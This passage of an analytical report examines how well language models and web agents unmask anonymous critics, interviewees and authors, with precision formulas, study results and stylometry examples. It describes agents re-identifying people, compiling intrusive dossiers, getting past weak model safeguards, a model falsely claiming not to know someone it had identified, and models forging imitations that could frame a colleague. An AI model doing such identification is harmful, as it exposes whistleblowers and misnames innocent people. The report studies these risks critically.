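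| Films discussed in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

None of these opinions is revealing by itself, and the test withheld everything else that the people had written.

The other Reddit test split 5,000 accounts by time, with a one-year gap between the halves, and placed the later halves in a pool of 10,000. This resembles someone abandoning one account and starting another. The method matched the two halves of 67.3% of the accounts at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%, while the adapted Netflix method matched less than 0.5% at either level. All the accounts had at least 200 comments spread over three years or more, so the result applies to regular posters.

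| Test | Candidate pool | Netflix method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit, split by film forum | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit, split by time | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

For accounts split by time, the researchers drew a line through their results for pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and extended it to a pool of one million, 100 times larger than any they measured. The line gives about 35% recall at 90% precision, which they describe as a coarse estimate with large margins of error.

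### When most targets have no match

In all the results above, every target had a match in the pool. A real searcher seldom knows whether the target has one. An employer looking for its employees' Hacker News accounts will find that most of them have none, and a company that checks an anonymous critic against its staff list may find no match because the critic is a customer.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes in such cases:

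Precision = π×TPR / [π×TPR + π×FMR + (1 − π)×FPIR]

π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of people with a match whom the search matches to the wrong candidate. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, applies to targets with no match in the pool, and is the share of them for whom the search returns a match anyway.

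In a hypothetical search with a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.03 and an FPIR of 0.02, precision is 0.5/0.53, or about 94%, if every target has a match. If an employer instead searches for 10,000 people and only 100 of them have an account in the pool, the search matches 50 of the 100 correctly and three to the wrong account. It also returns a match for 2% of the other 9,900, which adds 198 wrong matches. Only 50 of its 251 matches are right, a precision of about 20%.

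| Share of targets with a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 94% |
| One in two | 91% |
| One in ten | 70% |
| One in a hundred | 20% |
| One in ten thousand | 0.25% |

This matters for the worry that cheap searches let a company go after everybody at once. A company investigating one hostile account that it has good reason to think an employee runs is near the top of the table. A company that sweeps its whole workforce or a whole forum is probably much further down. Under the cost model's invented figures, it would lose money by acting on matches with a precision below 73%.

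The same problem would have arisen at Barclays. If Jes Staley was right that the first letter came from outside the bank, a search limited to current staff could only have returned no match or the name of an employee who hadn't written it.

A searcher can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate from their real data that, with a stricter cutoff, the method would still find 9% of the people who have a match even if only one target in 10,000 has one, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

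There is little evidence that the search could reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one in 10,000 targets had a match. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the search would correctly identify nine. To keep 90% precision, it could return only one wrong name, a false positive rate of about one in a million. The test included only 5,000 targets without a match, too few to measure a rate that low.

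If none of those 5,000 produced a wrong name at the strict cutoff, the estimated rate is zero, and the formula then gives the same precision however rare the matches are. This would explain why the researchers' curve stops falling at about 9%. But zero in 5,000 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700. At that rate, the search would return some 600 wrong names for every nine right ones. A much larger test would be needed to settle whether mass searches for rare critics work.

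### How far the results apply to real critics

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had linked their account to their real name, and so had little reason to be careful about what they revealed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Cleaning the text did not remove this difference, because the model took out only what would lead directly to the owner. It left in employers, towns, hobbies and the names of colleagues, several of which a whistleblower writing under a pseudonym would probably omit. The cleaning may also have missed a few unique details, which would make the test even easier.

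Splitting Reddit accounts avoids the problem of people who had identified themselves, but both halves come from one person who wrote under one name and wasn't trying to keep them apart. Someone who keeps a secret second account is likely to avoid the subjects they discuss on their main one.

The researchers reply that these biases inflate recall but not the rate of wrong guesses. They see no reason why a well-calibrated search should make more mistakes on an average profile than on a test profile, so they focus on settings with very few errors.

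That reply is reasonable, but a retaliator cares about precision, which depends on both rates. If the agent identified real critics at a tenth of the rate it identified the 338 Hacker News users, and still made 25 wrong guesses in a group of the same size, it would name about 23 people correctly and 25 wrongly. Its precision would fall from 90% to under 50%. A searcher could tighten the cutoff to restore the precision, but would then find even fewer people.

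The web agent's rate of wrong guesses also varied between groups in the researchers' own tests. It named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the Reddit users seeking career advice and 20% of the academics. The last two groups were small and the agent had no adjustable cutoff, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives a company some reason to doubt that an error rate measured on one group will hold for another.

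Lermen and colleagues also argue that their methods probably generalise because they worked in many different settings. The language models beat older methods in every test, which supports the claim that this advantage generalises. The tests are much weaker evidence for any particular recall, which ranged from 2.8% to 45.1% at 99% precision.

### Whether the models were remembering the answers

A language model trained on Hacker News may have been trained on a user's account page, including the LinkedIn link that the researchers later removed. The model would then be recalling the answer instead of inferring it. This would matter for critics who have never publicly linked their accounts to their names, because the model would have no such link to recall.

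The researchers give three answers to the concern that the models had memorized people from their training data. The models did better when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memorization. LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data, although Hacker News and Reddit probably are. And if a model has memorized people, that is also a threat to their privacy.

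Later work has weakened the argument from longer reasoning. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the username behind a single Reddit comment, without web access or a list of candidates. They found that longer reasoning also helps a model recall people it is only slightly familiar with. Among accounts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

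Memory clearly plays some part in this kind of search. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built 822 synthetic interview transcripts around real people whose identities were known to the researchers, and tested several models with and without web search. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory alone. Wen and Li estimate that two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, would still identify roughly half of the people they identified with web search if they could not retrieve any evidence.

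Desai and colleagues' results suggest that people who post often in a forum are the most exposed in this way. All the comments in their Reddit test were newer than the models' training data, so a model could have been trained on the commenter's earlier writing but not on the comment itself. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of comments overall, 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. A username is not a person's name, but being matched to one is a real danger for somebody who is well known on a site and uses a throwaway account there to criticise an employer.

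The third answer therefore holds for people who have posted a lot on sites that AI companies use for training. A model is less likely to identify a newcomer with a short posting history from memory, but it can still search the web for clues.

### Criticism and newer results

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code, agent and processed data because they thought the risk of misuse was too great. This makes exact replication difficult, but other groups have since tested parts of the argument.

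Wen and Li's experiment supports the calibrate stage. For the six strongest model set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names the models proposed were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high confidence. A searcher can therefore get reliable names by keeping only the high-confidence ones. Like the tests at ETH Zurich, however, this one used people who had disclosed who they were, and every transcript described a real person whom the models could in principle find. It does not measure how often a model names somebody when the right person cannot be found.

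Ko and colleagues criticise earlier demonstrations, including the one by Lermen and colleagues, for not varying the type of clue, the wording of the task or what the searcher already knows. In their own controlled test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was a harmless analysis that did not ask for anyone's identity. A manager who asks an agent to summarise anonymous complaints could therefore receive a name without requesting one. Unlike in the Barclays case, a regulator might then find no explicit request to investigate.

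*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 1 December 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's name and writes a dossier on them from public sources. In February, Lermen and colleagues had estimated that their agent did in minutes what might take an investigator hours. This time the researchers hired professional investigators for comparison. On intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, the agent did as well as the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the costs at $16 and nearly $300.

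This price for a human investigator was measured on a different task from unmasking an account, but it is far below the $10,000 in the cost model's invented example. If an investigator charges $300, the invented company already finds it worthwhile to pursue a critic whose silence is worth about $5,100. Cutting the price to $16 lowers that figure only to about $4,500. AI may therefore change less for a company with one target than the comparison between $10,000 and $4 implied. For 1,000 targets, the bill falls from $300,000 to $16,000, which is more likely to change a decision.

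The dossiers could also help a retaliator who has already identified a critic. They cost about $100 each and averaged 12,800 words, according to 爱范儿. The 89 volunteers who read their own rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent sometimes found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs. eBay sent people to follow its critics, but a retaliator with such a dossier could expose or threaten a critic without doing so.

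Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. In the cost model, these measures raise *c* for somebody who needs 89,000 accounts, but they do little to stop a company that is interested in one account and can read all its posts in a browser. The researchers doubt that AI providers can block such searches, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Deleting old posts removes them from web searches, but Desai and colleagues point out that models already trained on them keep what they learned.

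## Re-identifying people quoted in anonymized interviews

An insider who talks to a journalist or researcher may have no pseudonymous account with old posts to search. The only material is then a conversation about work, and the interviewer removes names before publishing any of it. Several researchers have tested how well this protects interviewees, starting with interviews that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025.

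### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic (2025) had its Claude model interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, and each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The company published the transcripts with the participants' consent after redacting some details. Participants evidently told the interviewer things they kept from their colleagues. In the general group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker had stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI.

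The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from first idea to final result. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to match these descriptions to publications. One language model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each transcript and rated its confidence in each candidate. Seven transcripts had a match rated "very high", and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' built-in safeguards did not prevent the matching.

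Six is 25% of 24, but only 4.8% of the 125 scientists. Li's matches were to publications, which do not always identify one person. Some were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless something else in the interview tells them apart.

Li rejected the seventh match because the scientist's main project was apparently still under review. But the search had found earlier papers with similar methods and some of the same authors, and Li thinks identification will become likely once the new paper appears. A transcript that is safe when released can therefore become identifiable later.

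Some of the scientists criticised their colleagues, and others described uses of AI that may have broken the rules of their institution or a journal. A colleague or employer who recognised them could punish them for either.

Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release. She suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants to consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An Anthropic spokesperson repeated the point about consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and added that the company follows rigorous protocols when research participants expect anonymity.

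The participants may well have expected to remain anonymous, since the interviewer had assured the general group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic could keep that promise itself but could not control what readers of the transcripts did. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it may publish their de-identified responses or share them with outside researchers and journalists, depending on the choices they make during the session.

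### A second attempt without an answer key

Lermen and colleagues ran their web-searching agent on 33 of the same scientists, those who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82%. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the public profile of the academic the agent named. Because the researchers count refusals and abstentions together, it is unclear how many of the 22 scientists the model's safeguards protected.

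Eleven names are too few for a reliable estimate of precision. Even if the researchers judged every name correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 95%.

The judgements are also uncertain, because nobody has published a list of the interviewees. The researchers compared each transcript with the candidate's public record, which is largely the same evidence the agent used to choose that person, so a close collaborator of the real interviewee might pass. Li's six matches have the same weakness. Both groups withheld the names to protect the participants, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Li sent Anthropic some examples to verify, but the reply she describes was about consent.

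Li later worked with Wen to search for all 1,250 interviewees, using repetition as a check. When a search confidently named somebody, they ran it up to four times and kept the match only if the same name came back at least three times. Of the 72 transcripts that went through this test, 42 passed. One more match came from a different kind of search, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the dataset. Repeating a search removes unstable answers, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

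### Simulated interviews with known answers

Because the real interviews had no answer key, Wen and Li simulated the 822 interviews in *AgentDoxx*. They started with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people with unusual jobs or experiences invite questions. A language model collected facts about each person from web pages the person had linked to. Another model turned those facts into an interview about AI at work, with eight main questions based on Anthropic's. The researchers then removed the names of people, the titles of the speakers' own works and the names of companies they had founded. They published their results in October 2026 but withheld the transcripts to prevent misuse.

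Thirty people judged a mixture of simulated and real interviews and told the two apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups, which differed in the model, the amount of reasoning and whether the model could search the web. The best five each correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Two of those five used models whose weights anyone can download, so a retaliator could run them without an AI company monitoring their use.

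These rates are far above the 3.4% for Anthropic's real interviews. Part of the gap is due to the models, since the search through the real transcripts relied on a small one, GPT-5.4-mini. The simulated interviews were also easier to re-identify because every personal fact in them came from the web, whereas a real interviewee mentions many things that have never appeared online. The researchers blocked search results from r/IAmA, but they don't mention blocking the pages that supplied the facts. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

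### Why removing names was not enough

Li's six scientists could be identified from how they described their work. Their accounts matched the publications on methods, results, timing, team make-up and technical vocabulary. Several revealed some of these details only in answer to the interviewer's follow-up questions, and together the details fitted one project. Li told Northeastern that people "may not fully realize what they have shared" when they disclose it gradually.

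The same thing happened in the simulated interviews. A job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone without any proper nouns. Software that masks names looks for set categories, such as people, places and organizations, so it leaves "I ran the trial for three years before moving to the coast" unchanged.

Wen and Li tested protections on 143 of their transcripts, using 12 of the set-ups. They chose only transcripts that at least one set-up had already solved, so the starting accuracy of 75.1% is much higher than in the main experiment. People's names had already been removed from these transcripts, and the masking in the table removed the remaining names of places and organizations. The table shows the average over the 12 set-ups and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest models.

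| Protection | Text changed | Correctly named, average | Correctly named, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask remaining names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase the revealing passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Delete the revealing passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
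| Tell the model not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% | 7.0% |

The researchers trained a small model on records of successful searches to recognize the phrases that had led to the person. Deleting the passages it found more than halved the average accuracy, but Kimi K3 still named over half of the people. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a related method that looks for searchable combinations of phrases and makes details more general where the interview's topic does not need them.

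False details worked about as well as deletion and required fewer changes. With them, none of the 12 set-ups could identify the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. In the others, the false details sometimes failed because the true ones remained elsewhere in the conversation. Some reasoning models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. Journalists could hardly use this method, since it means publishing things the source did not say.

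Telling the model not to identify anyone produced the lowest average accuracy, but a retaliator can leave that instruction out. It can only help against accidental identification, such as when a manager only wants a summary of anonymous complaints. Even then it is incomplete, because in 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, its searches had already found the right one, and a manager who could read the search record would see it there. In 58% of such cases, the model withheld the name but still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details.

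### From scientists to lab insiders

Scientists publish their projects under their own names, so a search engine can help link a project described in an anonymized interview to a person. An engineer or safety researcher at an AI company may work for years on projects that never appear in public. If that person describes an internal test to a reporter, there may be no web page connecting them to it.

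In the simulated interviews, once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time. Getting the name to appear was harder, and the best set-up did so for only 53.3% of the transcripts. Results also varied greatly by occupation. Counting only high-confidence answers, the set-ups identified an average of 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's affiliation, field and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

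Some lab staff are easier to identify from an anonymized interview than others. A researcher who publishes papers and then criticises the same line of work in an interview is as easy to identify as a professor. One of 200 engineers on a large model is more like an actor and harder to identify, at least for a stranger searching the web.

An employer already has a list of its staff, so it can skip searching the web for a name, the step at which the models most often failed. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and an interview contains two clues, such as a team and a starting date, that each fit one employee in 30. If the clues are independent, about one employee fits both. Among eight billion people, two independent clues that each fit one person in 30 would leave almost nine million matches.

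None of the interview experiments gave the searcher a staff list. The nearest evidence is Lermen and colleagues' test of matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. When they shrank the pool to 100 accounts, the method found 82% of the people at 90% precision, and with a pool of ten it found 90%. A short interview usually contains less information than those accounts' post histories, but an employer can compare it with records that outsiders don't see, such as project assignments and calendars.

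A small workforce can also leave a searcher with several people who fit equally well. If five employees worked on a project and nothing else in the interview separates them, picking one gives a precision of 20%, far below the 73% that the invented company in the cost model needed. A mistake would most likely harm one of the insider's closest colleagues, since the other four worked on the same project. One more detail, such as a remark about having joined from a university, could narrow the five to one.

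Unlike Anthropic's researchers, journalists seldom publish a whole transcript, which helps protect their sources. In the simulated interviews, 47.7% of the personal details were in the first answer, where people explained what they did. Wen and Li traced the successful searches on Anthropic's real transcripts and found that these also often drew on the opening exchange. A reporter who prints only the criticism therefore withholds many of the clues. But readers want to know why they should believe an unnamed source. A description such as "a person who worked on the model's safety tests" helps them judge, but the employer can also use it to work out which team to look at.

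## Identifying an author from writing style

A reporter who leaves out an insider's job and career still has to print some of the insider's words, which may resemble the insider's other writing. Stylometry identifies authors by their writing habits rather than by what the text says. Lermen and colleagues' searches relied mostly on what people had disclosed about their lives, so a critic who discloses nothing may escape them but still have a recognisable style. The risk depends largely on how many people the searcher has to consider and how much of their writing is available to the searcher.

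### What stylometry counts

Writers constantly choose between phrases that mean the same thing. Juola, in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, gives the example of a fork lying "to", "on" or "at" the left of a plate. Most people make such choices out of habit, without noticing. Function words, such as "by", "of" and "since", are especially useful for identifying an author because they occur in texts on every subject. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*, essays that argued for the US Constitution under a shared pseudonym. Alexander Hamilton never wrote "whilst", James Madison never wrote "while", and Madison used "by" twice as often as Hamilton.

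Programs also count punctuation marks, word lengths, sentence lengths and grammatical structures, but any one of these reveals little. Arvind Narayanan estimates in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that a preference for "since" over "because" typically supplies less than one bit of information. One bit halves a list of candidates. Singling out one person among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a program has to combine many habits.

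A manager could compare an unsigned complaint with emails from each of three suspects by measuring how often the writer uses "by" and how long the sentences are on average. If writers typically differ by about 3 uses of "by" per 1,000 words and by about 4 words in average sentence length (both figures are invented), the manager divides the gap between a suspect and the complaint on each feature by the typical difference for that feature. This puts both features on one scale, and the average of the two results is the suspect's distance from the complaint. The method is a small version of Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in the field.

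| Writer | "By" per 1,000 words | Words per sentence | Distance from the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 10 | 22 | |
| Suspect A | 6 | 24 | (1.33 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.92 |
| Suspect B | 12 | 15 | (0.67 + 1.75) / 2 = 1.21 |
| Suspect C | 11 | 23 | (0.33 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.29 |

Suspect C is closest. But the calculation always has a closest suspect, even if a fourth person wrote the complaint.

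Koppel, Schler and Argamon, in *Authorship Attribution*, describe the simplest form of the problem as a short, closed list of suspects, plenty of text by each, and an anonymous text of reasonable length. An employer with a long complaint and a handful of suspects may come close to this. When the author could be anyone, the candidates may not include the real one, and many strangers' writing will resemble the text by chance.

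### Four candidates for Robert Galbraith

In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* revealed that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by a supposed newcomer named Robert Galbraith. The newspaper had received an anonymous tip on Twitter naming her, and one of its reporters then asked Juola, who develops stylometry software at Duquesne University, to test it.

Juola compared *The Cuckoo's Calling* with one novel by Rowling and one each by the crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He divided the book into 11 sections and ran four tests, each matching every section to the closest of the four authors.

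| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

One test clearly favoured McDermid, but only Rowling came first or second in all four tests. Juola called the result "suggestive" and said it proved nothing. He estimated that an author picked at random would rank in the closer half of the candidates on every test one time in 16. This estimate assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful because they all count features of the same text.

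The tip made a match more reliable by shortening the list of suspects. Suppose the real author always passes the tests and the one in 16 figure is right, so that each other suspect has that chance of passing. If one of three suspects wrote the text, the other two produce an average of 0.125 false matches for every true one, so about nine in ten matches are right. With 200 suspects, about 12 people who didn't write the text would pass along with the author.

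Juola made a similar point when asked whether whistleblowers were now at risk. James (2013) quotes him in *The Authorship Algorithm* as saying that it was the tipster who violated Rowling's privacy, because nobody could feasibly check every potential author.

A suspect can also look like a close match because the comparison authors are poor alternatives. A reader of Juola's account pointed out that he had tested no men, although Galbraith was a man's name. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) objects to another comparison because it relies on a word-frequency table, supplied with a popular stylometry program, that covers authors who are not modern and wrote in a different genre.

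### Searching 100,000 blogs

A year before the Rowling case, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested a search that did not start from a tip. They compared writing samples with 100,000 blogs. Earlier studies that relied on style alone had covered about 300 authors. They reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, including the frequency of function words and of words in capitals, and left out words that would reveal the topic.

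In the main test, the researchers removed three posts from a blog and used the program to identify which blog they came from. Its top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with a one in 100,000 chance for a random guess, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. With 40 to 50 known posts by the author, about twice the average, the top guess was right 30% to 35% of the time.

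Allowing the program to abstain raised its precision from 20% to over 80% and halved its recall to about 10%. That precision exceeds the 73% that the hypothetical company in the cost model needed, but the program would fail to identify about nine in ten authors.

The test that most resembles a critic's situation used about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on their Google profiles. Given one blog, the program had to find the other. Its top guess was right only about 12% of the time. When it could abstain, just over half of its guesses were right, but it correctly matched about 6% of the blogs. People write differently in different places, which makes matching harder for an employer who has only someone's work emails to compare with an angry review or a forum post. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) studied this problem with blogs, tweets and Reddit comments.

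### What language models can do with samples and without

Language models can also measure style. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. Few employees have written enough to train a model on, but a larger model needs much less of a person's writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that uses Llama3-70B to estimate the likelihood that an unsigned text and a sample have the same author. The method picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time on blogs and texts from IMDb.

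Longer texts are still easier to match. *AuthBench* (2026) found that the best system's top five results included the right match for 19% of short texts and 54% of the longest ones.

Without samples of the candidates' writing, a model can rely only on what it already knows about them. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), three open-weight models received only a text and a list of names. The best of them, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three names and 8.0% with 15, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for random guessing.

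The strongest commercial models do far better, at least on people who have published a lot. Desai and colleagues tested them on 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers are anonymous critics, and researchers whose papers are rejected may want revenge. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorized who wrote them. As in the researchers' Reddit test, each model worked from a single text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that a retaliator could run privately, managed 5.4%.

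The conference also publishes a list of reviewers, which anyone could give to the model. Some reviewers had opted out, so the list covered only 84.1% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. With the list, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76.1% of the sample, or about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed. The researchers had told the model to choose from the list, so any name it gave for the 15.9% whose author was not listed was wrong.

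Fable 5.2's reported confidence was a useful guide to whether its answers were right. On the public texts in the study, such as new stories and Reddit comments, it reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It therefore correctly identified who wrote about 22% of the texts. The method in the bloggers' study did this for 10% at 80% precision, but it compared blogs with known samples and used no memory of famous writers.

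Safeguards made little difference. The researchers sent most requests through an API, the connection software developers use, and Fable 5.2 answered for all but 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same model gave no answer for 323.

### Unpublished drafts

Several writers have tested the models on their own drafts. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes an April 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from the first 125 words of an unpublished column. The model also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though it needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to do so. She got the same result on a friend's computer and through the API, so the model is unlikely to have identified her from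 her account. Other companies' models mostly named other well-known writers instead.

FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle on a similar test. Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, and fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Semafor journalist Tom Chivers replicated Piper's finding with part of his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have been trained on the book.

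In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities", yet Opus 4.7 named him from two new paragraphs on a subject he thinks he had hardly ever written about. In a separate conversation, the model claimed not to know him. People who replied to his post reported mixed results. One had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from the subject matter than the style.

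These tests show that identification is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Most of the people who tried them write a lot in public, and successes are probably more likely to be reported than failures.

### Famous writers and ordinary employees

On Reddit, the models were best at identifying people who post often, probably because the models had trained on those people's writing. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern with new short stories and novel excerpts. Fable 5.2 named the author of every piece by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and of 4% of the pieces by writers with no profile there.

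Among professionals, too, models more often identified people who were senior or whose names they knew. Six researchers contributed private reviews they had written for AI conferences. Opus 5.5 correctly named the author of 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior researchers, and 23% of the reviews by the other four. Among ICML 2020 reviewers, Fable 5.2 named 76% of those whose names it had rated as very familiar and none of those whose names it had rated as completely unfamiliar.

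Most employees are probably closer to the unfamiliar reviewers, except for AI lab staff who publish papers or blog. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, the model did not identify them. She still expects that within a year or two a company will be able to paste an anonymous review from Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers, into a model and learn who wrote it. The later results do not yet support that prediction for people without a public record. Fable 5.2 identified about 8% of the Reddit comments by accounts it did not know when set to maximum reasoning effort, and none at lower settings.

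An employer has its staff's emails and reports, so it can give the model samples by a few suspects, as in the test with ten candidates, instead of relying on the model's memory. None of these studies used workplace emails. Narayanan and colleagues saw accuracy drop between two blogs by the same person, which suggests that an employer's search would be less accurate than the 85% in the ten-candidate test.

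### Shared topics and AI prose

A model asked who wrote a text can use the text's subject as well as its style. This matters when a manager treats the answer as evidence, because colleagues often write about the same subjects. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticises earlier studies for relying on obvious clues in the text and for testing models on material that might have been in their training data.

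Desai and colleagues tested how well a model could identify authors from a paper's topic, using 34 new research papers that a detector had labelled as human-written. They asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers likely to work on the subject. It named one of the authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. The full text adds technical detail as well as style, so the 23-point gain does not measure style alone.

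Reviewers who cited their own work in published peer reviews were identified 80% of the time, compared with 17% for other reviewers. In a sample of the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 tended to be right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier papers, and wrong when it commented on the review's layout. Technical reasoning and citations are part of a review's content, unlike the frequency of common words such as "by". If a whistleblower raises a concern that a colleague has often raised in public, the model could therefore name the colleague instead.

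AI-assisted writing removes many of the clues to who wrote a text. A commercial detector, Pangram, labelled about half of 1,559 published peer reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45.4% of the reviews labelled human, 23.8% of those labelled mixed and 3.5% of those labelled AI. Some of the difference may arise because less prominent reviewers, who are harder to name anyway, use AI more. If people in an office draft their emails with the same AI tool, the samples that an employer compares will also contain the tool's style, and several suspects may look alike.

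AI can also produce false evidence. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. Among 166 users whom it knew well and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user in 74 cases (45%). The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers. But a manager who relies on the model could blame someone for a text that a colleague had generated to frame them.

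### The wrongly named colleague

When Piper asked who had written a friend's messages from a private chat group, the model named two other members, including Piper. Given another friend's writing, it named a different mutual friend. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their friends. The same would apply to colleagues who share jargon and edit each other's documents. If the model names the wrong colleague, it may well be the one who publishes the most, because the model was trained on more of that person's writing.

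Fable 5.2, the best model, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 anonymous posts would still get about 30 confident but wrong identifications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made such errors in 5.1% of its answers, which would produce about 510.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is an imperfect check on its answer. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five attempts for 32.6% of Reddit comments, but it was right all five times for only 25% of the comments. In nearly a quarter of the cases where its answer never changed, it named the wrong author or declined to name anyone.

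The reasons a model gives do not prove that it named the right person either. Piper found that they were often nonsense even when the name was right. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, checked 5,414 factual claims in four models' explanations of the ICML reviews, and searches supported 95.9% of them. But a true claim may not be why the model chose that name. An explanation that correctly says an employee once worked on a project may persuade a manager, even though several colleagues also worked on it.

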